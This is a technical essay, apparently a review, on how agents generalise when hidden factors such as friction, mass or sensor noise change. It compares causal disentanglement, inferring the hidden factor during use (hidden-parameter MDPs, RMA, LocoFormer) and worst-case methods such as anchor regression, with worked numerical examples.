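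Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of actions needed. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), a survey, describes BISCUIT, a method that assumes that at each moment the agent either interacts with a factor or does not. Each factor must have a distinct pattern of interactions, so n factors require at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 2 actions. For ten factors that is 5, compared with 21 in the theorem above.

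### How well separation works in practice

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on artificial systems that satisfied its assumptions. They matched each feature to a factor and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score was 1. The score was 0.86 with five different actions and 0.96 with fifty. When they hid parts of the observation, which makes g non-invertible, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.53. It also fell when actions changed only the average or only the noise. The links among the factors were harder to recover. On a scale where 1 means every link is correct and none is missing, the best results were about 0.70.

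In one visual environment, a rival method without this guarantee retained nearly all the information about the state but mixed the factors together, as the encoding (a, b) does. A decoder that used all the method's features together explained 98.9% of the variation, but the score for individual factors was only 0.485.

*CausalVerse* (2025) finds the same gap when it tests existing methods on simulated scenes that do not satisfy their assumptions. On three physics scenes, one method explained 97% of the variation on average but scored only 0.43 for individual factors. The method was designed only to recover blocks of factors, and the factors within a block may remain mixed. That may be enough for a policy that uses the whole block, but not for one that needs a single factor from it.

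According to *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), every standard measure of identifiability fails in at least one common setting. When the factors are correlated, the matching score that Liu and colleagues use can reach 0.97 even if the factors have not been identified, because a feature that varies with one factor also varies with the other.

The agent's behaviour during data collection also affects what a model can learn. Suppose the next state is 0.5 × state + 0.3 × action, and the agent always chooses an action equal to the state, give or take 0.1. The rule "0.8 × state" then fits the data almost perfectly, with an extra squared error of about 0.0009. But it predicts that actions have no effect, so if the agent raises its action by 1, the prediction will be wrong by 0.3. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a general version of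 this for systems with linear dynamics and normal noise. The less an agent varies its actions along some direction in a given state, the more wrong a model can be about the effects of that direction, even when its training error is small. Even if the agent varies its actions enough, their theorem guarantees recovery of the state only up to a rotation, which still allows mixtures such as a and b.

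*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) reports a related failure with a simulated two-joint arm. The state was identifiable when the data covered the possible states broadly, but not when the data came from a policy that pursued a goal and so visited only a small part of them. An agent that is already good at its task may therefore produce poor data for separating the factors.

### Causal Curiosity

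An agent can also choose its actions to separate the factors. In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021) designed an agent that looks for experiments whose outcome depends on a single factor.

The block-pushing robot shows why the choice of experiment matters. By pushing, it cannot distinguish a 2 kg block on the rougher table from a 3.2 kg block on the original one, because both need the same force. Lifting the blocks takes 19.6 N and 31.36 N respectively on either table, so the robot can tell them apart with an upward pull of 25 N, which lifts only the lighter one.

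The agent has a set of training environments in which several factors vary at once, and it finds its experiments as follows:

1. It tries a sequence of actions in every environment and records what happens.
2. It fits a model with two clusters to the recordings. The reward is higher the fewer bits are needed to describe the recordings with this model, so a clean split into "rose" and "stayed down" earns more than a broad spread of outcomes.
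3. It searches for the sequence with the highest reward, and labels each environment 0 or 1 according to its cluster.
4. It repeats these steps within each cluster to find the next factor.

A scientist studying friction would keep mass constant. The agent cannot set the mass of a block, so in step 4 it selects environments where it estimates that the blocks have similar masses. In a new environment, it performs the experiments it has learned and gives the resulting labels to its policy.

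Sontakke and colleagues tested this with a simulated three-fingered robot and blocks that varied in mass, size and shape. Without any instruction, the robot learned to grasp and lift blocks to sort them by mass, and to roll them gently to tell spheres from cubes. Learning these behaviours took about 40% as much data as learning similar ones from a purpose-designed reward. In another test, the robot had to place blocks of new masses and sizes in a given position. The agent with labels did much better than one trained on the same environments without them, and its advantage grew when more factors varied.

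That comparison shows that information about hidden factors helps, but not that separating the factors does, because the baseline had no information about them in any form. The labels are also coarse, since a block slightly above the dividing line and one twice as heavy are both labelled "heavy".

### Factors that the agent can control

In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) compare what happens after an action with what happens when the agent does nothing. They use this comparison to separate the factors that the agent can individually change.

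One example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another for colour. The lamp starts off and comes on with probability 0.1 if nobody touches it, or 0.95 if someone presses the power switch. In either case, its light will be warm with probability 0.9. The outcome "on and warm" is then (0.95 × 0.9)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5 times as likely after the press as without it. For "on and cold", the ratio is (0.95 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1), again 9.5. The colour cancels, so the ratio depends only on the factor that the action changed. The ratio is also the same whether one calculates it from the true factors or from images, so the method can work with pixels.

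The algorithm, Action-Controllable Factorization, has four steps:

1. Collect images from before and after many actions, including "do nothing".
2. Encode each image as a list of features, and give each feature its own network, which scores how plausible its next value is after a given action.
3. Add up the scores and train classifiers to recognise each action by how its effects differ from those of doing nothing.
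4. At the same time, train the system to guess which action came between two images, and to pick the true next state out of a set of alternatives, so that it keeps the information needed for prediction.

A theorem guarantees one feature per factor, up to order and scale, if every factor responds to some action and each action's ratio depends on at most one feature. The paper only conjectures that step 3 leads to such a solution.

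The tests used three simple grid games: a taxi that carries passengers, a set of four rooms, and a locked door with a key. The method separated the factors better overall than the other methods tested, though not perfectly. In the game with the key, each feature explained 57% of the variation in its own factor on average, and the strongest overlap with another factor averaged 25%. Without the classifiers in step 3, the figures were 51% and 24%. Given the spread between runs, this difference is weak evidence that the method's central idea caused the improvement. These figures describe the representation, not the performance of an agent that uses it.

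In the same game, the method did not identify the door's vertical coordinate. The door's position changes from episode to episode, but no action can move it. A competing method that relies on links between factors partially recovered the position. A method that learns only from what the agent controls can therefore miss a varied factor, even if the agent needs it to reach the door.

### A world model in four parts

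A world model predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions, so the agent can compare plans before it acts. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds separated features to a large pretrained world model that predicts video. It divides the contents of each frame by whether the agent can control them and whether they affect the reward. For a robot that pushes a block towards a moving target, the block is controllable and relevant, the target is uncontrollable but relevant, the robot's shadow is controllable but irrelevant, and the wallpaper is neither controllable nor relevant.

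1. They freeze the part of the model that compresses each frame.
2. They train four networks to re-encode the compressed frame, one for each group. Only the controllable groups receive the action as an input, and only the relevant groups feed a network that predicts the reward. All four together must allow reconstruction of the frame.
3. They train the rest of the world model further, so that it predicts these groups instead of the original features.
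4. To act, the agent imagines many sequences of actions and chooses one with a high predicted reward.

The training data covered 200 tasks. The next table gives average scores on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Test | Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from training | 10 | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| New background | 2 | 0.088 | 0.246 |
| New object to push | 1 | 0.005 | 0.222 |
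| New maze layout | 3 | 0.432 | 0.377 |
| New environments | 4 | 0.028 | −0.055 |

The separated model did better with a new background or object, worse in all three new mazes, and no better than chance in new environments. As a control for the training tasks, Jha and colleagues trained the original model further without the four groups. It scored 0.167, so extra training did not explain the gain on those tasks. They report no such control for the changed tasks, where the gains were largest. Each result averages only 20 episodes per task, without a test of statistical significance.

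In another experiment, Jha and colleagues tested the separation directly by running two tasks twice, with identical movements but different backgrounds. The irrelevant groups accounted for 79% and 74% of the change in the representation, compared with 44% and 46% for equivalent parts of the original representation. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions.

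Despite its name, CausalDreamer does not learn how the factors influence each other. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) learns these influences as a causal graph over the hidden factors, on the grounds that a model without one cannot reliably predict the results of interventions.

### Factors that never change, or always change together

None of these methods can separate a factor that was fixed in training. *AnyGoal* (2026) excludes such factors from its definition of the state that the model should recover, so a block's colour is not part of that state if the block stays grey throughout training. The block-pushing robot learns the constant 4.9 without separating out the friction of 0.5. Friction would not satisfy the conditions of Liu and colleagues even if it varied, because a single image does not reveal it and pushing a block does not change it.

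Changing a factor that was fixed in training can also disturb features that were perfectly separate during training. Suppose the robot's encoder learned to extract the block's position from images taken under a single, unchanging lamp. Training did not determine how the encoder would respond to a different lamp, so a brighter one might shift every feature. The expectation that a change will affect only one part of the representation therefore applies only to factors that varied in training.

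Learning the factors separately can still make the robot's rule easier to correct. If the coefficient of friction rises to 0.8 and the robot has a separate feature for mass, only the constant in its rule is wrong. Measuring the force needed to move one block of known mass gives the new constant, 7.84.

Two factors that always change together cause a similar problem. If every training block is solid oak, mass is always proportional to volume, and the robot can represent both with one feature. If it then judges a hollow block's mass by appearance, it will push too hard. When the correlation is strong but imperfect, the data contain exceptions, but methods that require independent features handle them badly. The blog post on disentanglement gives the example of a driving agent trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars. Its researchers developed a second method, CMID, which requires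 the features to be independent only once the history of features and actions is taken into account. CMID coped better when such a correlation reversed. If every aggressive driver had a green car and nobody else did, the data would contain no exceptions to learn from.

Supporters reply that an agent able to experiment may create the missing variation itself. A robot with only one table, for example, could scatter sand on it. In *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that seeks out states in which it is uncertain what causes what, then sets one variable and checks which others change. They prove that a causal graph is identifiable if, for every link, some intervention acts on exactly one of the two variables it connects. The robot could therefore separate mass from volume by filling a hollow block with sand, which changes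 only its mass. In one setting of a simulated chemistry task, their model predicted unfamiliar states correctly 63% of the time, against 58% for the best rival. The spreads were 14 and 10 points respectively, so the difference may be due to chance.

A robot cannot change some factors, such as gravity or the age of its joints, and it needs a reason to vary those it can. The agent that Zhao and colleagues describe chooses among variables already on a list, so it would not investigate an unknown factor. Causal Curiosity needs no such list, but it rewards experiments that split the training environments into groups. If all the training happens at one table, friction is the same in every environment, so an experiment that isolates friction gets no reward until something else has made friction vary.

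## The case for inferring the hidden factor during use

A robot cannot change gravity or the age of its joints, but it can observe their effects. If its arm moves less than usual after the same command, the shortfall is evidence of how much its joints have worn. Supporters of adaptation therefore argue that an agent can estimate a changing factor from what happens and act on the estimate, so it doesn't have to ignore the factor or know its value in advance.

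Inferring the hidden factor during use still counts as zero-shot generalisation if the agent does no further training. Kirk and colleagues allow a policy to take the whole history of an episode as its input, so the same policy can act differently in different contexts.

### Hidden-parameter Markov decision processes

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that swings bats of various weights and lengths. Each new bat behaves a little differently, but an agent that has swung several should not have to start again. They define a hidden-parameter Markov decision process as

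(S, A, Θ, T, R, γ, P_Θ).

S, A and R are the states, actions and rewards, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Θ is the set of possible values of the hidden parameters, and P_Θ gives the probability of each. The transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ) gives the probability of the next state s′ when the hidden parameters are θ. This is a contextual MDP in which the agent cannot see the context, and the context affects only the transitions.

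The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible θ, and repeats four steps:

1. It chooses an action, given the current state and its belief.
2. It compares the outcome with what T predicts for each θ.
3. It multiplies its belief in each θ by the probability that T gave to the outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It chooses the next action using the new belief.

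Suppose the block-pushing robot has trained on tables with friction 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. It now faces one of them, without knowing which, and pushes a 2 kg block with a force of 12 N. Its sensor measures an acceleration of 1.4 metres per second squared. If the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the robot's belief about the table's friction changes as follows.

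| Friction | Belief before | Predicted acceleration | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.3% | 3.06 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 1.10 | 97.2% |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 0 | 2.3% |

How much the robot learns depends on what it does. A push of 5 N would not move the block on any of the three tables, so it would leave the robot's belief unchanged. An ideal agent would therefore sometimes choose an action for the information it brings. Computing such a plan exactly is usually intractable, so Doshi-Velez and Konidaris let their agent act on its average estimate.

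One test of this approach used the acrobot, a pendulum with two links that the agent swings upright by applying torque at the joint between them. The agent had data from eight combinations of link masses and was tested on sixteen. It came close to the best possible performance within 5 episodes, while an agent that started from a single average model of all the data needed 15.

The definition assumes that the hidden parameters fully determine the dynamics, that they stay constant during a task, and that the agent knows when a new task begins. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by letting the hidden parameter change during an episode, for example when an unfamiliar partner switches strategy.

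### Explicit system identification

System identification means estimating a model's parameters from recordings of the real system. In the standard form, which *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) sets out, engineers look for the parameters θ that minimise

Σ ‖f(sₜ, aₜ; θ) − sₜ₊₁‖²,

where f is one step of the simulator and sₜ₊₁ is the state that the robot actually reached. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports doing this for the friction, motor inertia and motor delay of a robot arm. The typical error in the simulated joint angles fell from about 7 degrees to under 2. But an estimate made once does not follow later changes.

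Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Preparing for the Unknown*, moved the estimation into the robot's control loop. They trained a policy in simulation with the true parameters among its inputs, and a separate network to estimate those parameters from the last few states and actions. At first the combination did much worse than the policy with the true values. They had trained the estimator only on recordings in which the policy had the right parameters, and these lacked the odd movements that wrong estimates cause. Once they added recordings in which the policy used the network's estimates, the combination nearly matched the policy with the true values. In one test, a simulated one-legged robot hopped along a track where the friction was 0.9 except on one stretch. The estimator detected the change, and the robot did better than one whose policy assumed 0.9 throughout.

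More recently, *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used a real robot arm to push a T-shaped block to a target position and orientation. A small metal weight near either the top or the bottom of the T shifted the block's centre of mass, which changed how it turned. Ten networks estimated the centre of mass from the last ten observations and actions, and GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, estimated it from photographs. The system averaged the two estimates, weighting each by 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty, so an estimate with half the uncertainty counted four times as much.

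| Information given to the policy | Successes, weight at top | Successes, weight at bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None (domain randomisation) | 5 of 21 | 19 of 24 |
| Estimate from pushing only | 3 of 21 | 19 of 24 |
| Estimate from photographs only | 1 of 21 | 22 of 24 |
| Both estimates | 12 of 21 | 24 of 24 |
| True centre of mass | 19 of 21 | 23 of 24 |

With the weight at the top, knowing the centre of mass made a large difference, but neither photographs nor pushing alone gave a good enough estimate. The estimate from photographs was about 2 cm too low. The estimate from pushing started near the average of the training range, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first pushes, based on that poor estimate, put the block in positions unlike those in training. In one trial, the estimate combining both sources took about 40 seconds to reach the true value.

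### Learned context encoders

Explicit identification has to recover physical values, which can be harder than the task requires. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used a learned summary instead. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, controls a four-legged robot in three stages:

1. In simulation, a network called an encoder compresses 17 values, including friction, load and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers. The policy receives these numbers as input, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
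2. A second network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct answers.
3. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest one.

The encoder is trained to maximise reward, so its eight numbers need to contain only what the policy can use. Kumar and colleagues point out that some physical parameters have identical effects on what the robot observes, so recovering each one may be impossible. The method can still succeed if the estimate leads to the right action.

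In simulation tests, parameters changed during an episode and sometimes went slightly beyond the training ranges. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of episodes. A policy trained on the same variation without any estimate succeeded in 62.4%, and one that relied on explicit estimates of the 17 values succeeded in 56.5%. When given the true values, the robot succeeded in 76.2%.

The researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the real robot's feet in plastic. The robot crossed the sheet in 90% of runs. In one run they analysed, the estimate of the hidden factor shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted after the robot had recovered its gait. With adaptation, the robot could carry up to 12 kg, its own weight. Without adaptation, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kg, but it did not move forward.

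### Memory without a separate estimate

An agent with memory can infer the hidden factor without a separate estimator. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck while 95 parameters varied in simulation. Their policy was a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. It learned to store whatever helped it earn reward, so the designers did not have to decide which parameters it should estimate.

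An agent's memory helps it infer the hidden factor only if training rewards its use, as randomised training does. *Learning Memory-Based Control for Human-Scale Bipedal Locomotion* (2020) reports that recurrent policies for a two-legged robot worked consistently on the real machine only when the simulated dynamics had varied during training. The successful policies stored information about the dynamics in their memory.

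In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended this approach to the robot's whole body. They trained one transformer on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. Motor settings, masses and joint limits also varied widely. Earlier walking policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history, while this one can use many seconds, including previous attempts. Training maximises the total reward over a series of attempts, so a policy earns more if it uses an early fall to walk better later.

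The test simulated ten commercial and research robots that had not appeared in training, each in 1,000 environments. The score measures progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, from the start | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 |
| Transformer with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 |
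| Specialist trained on the robot in question | 0.99 |

Practice helped most on a two-legged robot without ankles, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. The recurrent network's low score shows that memory does not guarantee adaptation. In demonstrations on real robots, the policy also handled changes that were not part of its training. When the team locked one knee of a four-legged robot, the robot walked on its other three legs.

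### Why adapting can beat ignoring the factor

An adaptive agent can use the relations that an invariant policy discards. It learns how these relations differ between environments and applies the version that fits the current environment.

In the thermometer example, the best weights depend on t, the variance of the thermometer's noise. The agent cannot measure t directly in a new building, but it can estimate it, because the difference between the reading and the heater setting has a variance of 1 + t. After 100 independent readings in a building with t = 4, its estimate of t will typically be off by about 0.7. Its error in estimating the temperature will then be between 0.80 and 0.81, compared with 0.80 if it knew t exactly and 1 for the invariant rule, which uses only the heater.

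Kumar and colleagues found that a policy that estimated its context did better than one that could not, which also supports inferring the hidden factor during use. However, the weaker policy was trained with domain randomisation, not an invariance method, so the experiment does not directly compare inference with invariance.

### When friction looks like mass

The thermometer agent assumes that thermometer quality is the only thing that changes. If something else changes, the agent may attribute the effects to thermometer quality.

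Suppose the block-pushing robot has no scale. It trains on its original table, where friction is always 0.5, with blocks of 1 to 3 kg. To estimate a block's mass, it slowly increases its push until the block starts to slide, then divides the force by 4.9. This gives the correct mass throughout training.

Now the friction coefficient is 0.8 and the block has a mass of 1.5 kg, so it resists with a force of 0.8 × 1.5 × 9.8 = 11.76 N. The robot infers a mass of 11.76/4.9 = 2.4 kg. This estimate does not look unusual, because it is well inside the range of masses the robot was trained on. The next table shows the consequences.

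| Quantity | Robot's prediction (2.4 kg, friction 0.5) | True value (1.5 kg, friction 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Force to start the block sliding | 11.76 N | 11.76 N |
| Force to lift the block | 23.52 N | 14.7 N |
| Distance it slides when released at 1 m/s | 10.2 cm | 6.4 cm |

The robot pushes the block correctly despite misjudging its mass and friction, because the push depends on the product of the two. Lifting depends on mass alone, so the robot applies 8.82 N too much and the block accelerates upwards at nearly 6 metres per second squared. Sliding distance depends on friction alone, so the robot gets that wrong too. The argument that an estimate need only lead to the right action therefore holds for the tasks and contexts in which the agent trained, but can fail on others.

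Real systems also pass estimates on in this way. The robot in *D-REX* (2026) estimates an object's mass from human demonstrations and its own grasps, then scales its grip force to that estimate, so any error in the mass also affects the force.

An agent that misreads the factor can still do better than one that ignores it. Suppose the thermometer agent enters a draughty building where the room's own noise has variance 3 instead of 1, and the thermometer is good, with t = 1. The readings scatter widely around the heater setting, so the agent wrongly infers that t = 3. It gives the thermometer a weight of 0.25 when the best weight is 0.75. Its error is 1.75, more than twice the best possible error of 0.75 but still below the heater-only rule's error of 3.

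### Richer estimates, surprise and further learning

One reply from supporters of adaptation is that the robot can correct its estimate quickly. If it updates the estimate a tenth of a second into the lift, the block has risen only 3 cm, and the robot can reduce the force. This helps when a brief error does no damage.

Another option is to give the agent more hidden variables, so that it can represent mass and friction separately. The method of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris does not fix the number of variables in advance. When they varied the mass and length of a pole on a cart, the method found one component shared by all the poles and three that differed between them. But the shared component represents the average dynamics, so it would include the effect of a friction that never varied. The method also learns its components before use and afterwards adjusts only their weights, so it could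 not add one for friction on the new table. A larger memory has a similar limitation, because as long as friction was always 0.5, a robot earned full reward by treating resistance as a measure of mass.

An agent trained on a broad range of conditions may learn hidden variables that also fit some changes it did not meet in training. A locked knee, for example, is much like a joint with very tight limits, which may be why LocoFormer could handle it. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their system can handle changes in parameters it does not estimate.

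The agent can also look for signs that none of its explanations fits. Once the robot has lifted the block, the push implies 2.4 kg and the lift implies 1.5 kg, and no single mass fits both. The robot could then stop or ask for help. Similarly, Wang and colleagues use disagreement among their ten networks to detect when the estimate from pushing is unreliable. However, ten networks all trained at friction 0.5 would probably all estimate 2.4 kg. The robot would detect the problem only after an action whose outcome depended differently on mass and friction, which might be too late for a fragile block.

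After such a surprise, the agent can continue learning. One push and one careful lift are enough if the robot knows the formula. The lifting force gives a mass of 14.7/9.8 = 1.5 kg, and the ratio of the two forces gives a friction coefficient of 11.76/14.7 = 0.8. An agent without the formula needs more data, and the environment may change again before it has finished learning. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, a method that tuned the eight numbers through repeated trials in the test environment used 40,000 samples and succeeded in only 41.7% of episodes, because it adapted too slowly to the changing conditions.

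### The cost of finding out

The most practical objection is that an agent has to act before it has enough information to act well. Kumar and colleagues note that even three to five minutes of walking on rocks could be infeasible for an untrained robot, because it would often fall and damage itself. Their method avoids this by learning in simulation how to adapt, but it still needs a fraction of a second of real movement. LocoFormer sometimes falls before it has adapted enough to walk.

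Whether inferring the hidden factor during use helps depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. When too strong a push sent the 2 kg block off the table, the best single push, 8.88 N, moved it on only 31% of the tables. A robot that can try again can start with that push and add 3 N, the safe margin, each time until the block moves. This works on every table in at most four attempts, and the robot loses only time on the failed ones. If the robot gets only one attempt, it gains nothing from learning from the result.

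An agent could avoid risky experiments by learning from recordings of people, but those people may have responded to factors that are hidden from the agent. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 100 human demonstrations of pushing the T-shaped block. It succeeded in about 21% of trials with the weight at the top and 50% with the weight at the bottom. They suspect that the people could see where the weight was and adjusted their pushes, while the policy lacked that information.

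da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call such a factor a hidden confounder, because it influences both the recorded actions and their outcomes. In their example, doctors prescribe aggressive treatment when they sense that a patient is severely ill. The records then link the treatment to bad outcomes even if it helps. As with the shorts, random assignment would break the link, but here it would mean experimenting on patients. One of the survey's own algorithms instead infers the confounder from the sequence of events. On benchmarks that da Costa Cunha and colleagues built themselves, it closed the whole gap between a standard agent and one that could see the confounder.

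## The case for planning for the worst case

An agent that infers a hidden factor needs at least one outcome to learn from, and that first outcome may be an accident. Supporters of worst-case planning accept that training leaves the effects of some changes undetermined. They want designers to state which changes could occur and choose the policy whose worst result across those changes is the least bad. Such a policy may do somewhat worse in familiar conditions, but the designers have a limit on how badly it can fail.

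### Robust optimisation over a set of environments

Robust optimisation minimises the largest loss, instead of the average, over a chosen set of environments E:

minimise over f: max over e in E: Rₑ(f),

where Rₑ(f) is the average loss of the predictor f in environment e. For an agent, the equivalent is to maximise the lowest return.

Robust optimisation can help with a fixed factor, as the thermometer example shows. Suppose every training building has a good thermometer, with t = 1. Ordinary training then gives the heater setting and the reading equal weights, and the error would rise from 0.5 to 2.75 in a building with t = 10. If the designers know that bad thermometers exist and judge that t will never exceed 10, robust optimisation gives the reading a weight of only 1/11. This raises the error in the training buildings to 0.83, but keeps it below 0.91 in every building with t up to 10.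 Both figures are lower than the heater-only rule's error, which is 1 everywhere.

No training building had a bad thermometer, so the protection comes from the designers' knowledge of how t affects the reading. Without such knowledge, they can use distributionally robust optimisation, where the set contains every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. The set also covers unknown factors, such as wear in a robot's joints, as long as their effect is small enough. But it includes many changes that no real cause would produce, and guarding against those reduces accuracy.

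### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, take the set of possible changes from the training data. Their method needs an anchor, a recorded variable that influences the others without being influenced by them, such as a label for the building or the laboratory batch. It divides each prediction error into a part that the anchor explains and a remainder. When the anchor is a building label, the explained part is the average error in that building. The method then chooses the weights b that

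minimise: E[(remainder)²] + γ × E[(explained part)²].

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression. A larger γ penalises the explained part more heavily, which pushes the average error in every building towards zero.

Their main theorem gives γ an exact meaning for linear systems. A shift adds a constant to a variable, and the change passes to everything that variable affects. The objective above equals the largest average squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains every shift in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the strength seen there. Choosing γ therefore means choosing this set. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) also describes this correspondence as exact.

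In one of their examples, the anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, H is hidden, and

X = A + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but H raises both, so a weight above 1 on X predicts Y better in training. The next table, calculated from these equations, gives the average squared error when a new environment replaces A with a constant shift.

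| Method | Weight on X | No shift | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.0 |
| γ = 1 (ordinary least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| γ → ∞ (the true effect) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The true effect gives the same error however large the shift, but it is the worst choice when nothing changes. Setting γ = 5 minimises the worst-case error for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real changes are seldom arbitrarily large, so full invariance is usually not worth the extra error it gives when shifts are small.

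The causal weight is not always the safe choice either. When the hidden variable H shifted instead of X, the causal weight did worse than ordinary least squares at every strength of shift. Anchor regression can also protect against shifts in H, if the anchor moved H during training.

The protection grows with the size of the shifts seen in training and extends only in their directions. If the anchor never moved some input in training, γ multiplies a shift strength of zero in that direction, so raising γ adds no protection there.

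### When training shows only some directions of change

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask what the best possible method could achieve when a change goes in a new direction. In their model, the inputs X and the outcome Y in environment e are

Xₑ = Aₑ + η

Yₑ = βᵀXₑ + ξ.

The shift Aₑ differs between environments, while the true weights β and the joint distribution of the noise terms η and ξ stay the same. The noise terms may be correlated, for example because a hidden variable affects both, but the shift is independent of them. One training environment has no shift and serves as the reference.

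Write θ for the true weights together with the variances and covariances of the noise. The designers also state a limit on the size and direction of future shifts. The robust risk of a predictor with weights b is its largest average squared error over the permitted shifts:

R_rob(b; θ) = max over permitted shifts: E[(Y − bᵀX)²].

This number depends on θ, which the training data may not determine. The worst-case robust risk therefore takes a second maximum, over every θ that fits all the training environments:

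max over θ that fit the training data: R_rob(b; θ).

A case with two features shows the difference. The noise in each feature has variance 1, and the training environments shift only the first feature. Two worlds are possible:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True weights | (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) |
| Covariance between the second feature's noise and the outcome's noise | 0.5 | 0 |
| Variance of the outcome's noise | 1.25 | 1 |

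In world A, the outcome's noise is half the second feature's noise plus independent noise with variance 1. The second feature never shifts in training, so it equals its own noise. The outcome therefore equals the first feature plus 1.5 times the second, plus the independent noise with variance 1. World B has the same equation, so the two worlds fit every training environment equally well.

Ordinary least squares and anchor regression with any γ above zero learn the weights (1, 1.5) in both worlds. Suppose the mean of the second feature rises by 4. In world B the predictor is still correct, and its average squared error is 1. In world A the true effect of the rise is 4, but the predictor adds 6, so its average squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. If we allow shifts of up to 4 in the second feature, the robust risk is 5 in world A and 1 in world B, so the worst-case robust risk over the two worlds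 is 5.

The next table compares other weights on the second feature, with the weight on the first kept at 1. The last column shows the maximum over every world that fits the training data and has a second weight between −2 and 2, not just A and B.

| Weight on the second feature | No shift | Shift of 4, world A | Shift of 4, world B | Shift of 4, worst of all worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.25 | 19.25 | 39.25 | 67.25 |
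| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5.25 | 145.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.06 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 170.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 197.00 |

If the designers are sure that the world is A or B, a weight of 1.25 is best, because it limits the error to 2.06 in either world. If they know only that the second weight lies between −2 and 2, the safest choice is to ignore the second feature. Even that choice has a very high worst-case error, and its penalty in familiar conditions is 2.25.

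### The main theorem and the gene experiment

The theorem that Kostin and colleagues prove gives the worst-case robust risk as a sum of three terms:

γ′ × (C + ‖b_new‖)² + γ × (β_seen − b)ᵀM(β_seen − b) + R₀(b).

- R₀(b) is the error in the reference environment.
- The middle term penalises departures from β_seen, the part of the true weights that training identifies. M describes the shifts in the directions seen during training, and γ sets their strength.
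- The first term concerns new directions. γ′ is the square of the largest shift there, ‖b_new‖ is the size of the predictor's weights in those directions, and C is the largest size that the unidentified part of the true weights could have.

In the example, β_seen is (1, 0), C is 2 and γ′ is 4² = 16. With weights (1, 1.5), the middle term is zero, so the sum is 16 × 3.5² + 1 = 197, as in the table.

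The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error of any method. If C is above zero, the best achievable error grows in proportion to γ′, whereas for shifts in familiar directions the error levels off as the shifts get stronger. Once γ′ passes a threshold, the bound is exact and the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining from prediction there. For smaller shifts, the best predictor uses part of the information in those directions. In the example, giving the second feature no weight is best if it can shift by more than about 0.87, but if it can shift by at most 0.5, the best weight is 0.8.

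The worst-case robust risk can be infinite without a limit on C, so designers have to set one. They must also choose γ and γ′, which is easier if inputs from the new environment are available before the outcomes. Designers could see from those inputs that the second feature had risen by 4, for example, but not what effect the rise has.

Kostin and colleagues tested the method on measurements of gene activity in 162,751 single cells. Experimenters had suppressed one gene in some of the cells and left the others unaltered. The team selected 28 genes that were always active and predicted each one from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 unaltered cells with 20 in which one of the three input genes had been suppressed. The team built one set for each pairing of a predicted gene with an input gene, 84 in total. The test cells came from experiments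 on the same input gene, on the other two, or on a mixture, so that 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of them had changed in a direction absent from training. The team varied the strength of the shift by using only the altered cells closest to normal, from the closest 10% to the closest 90%.

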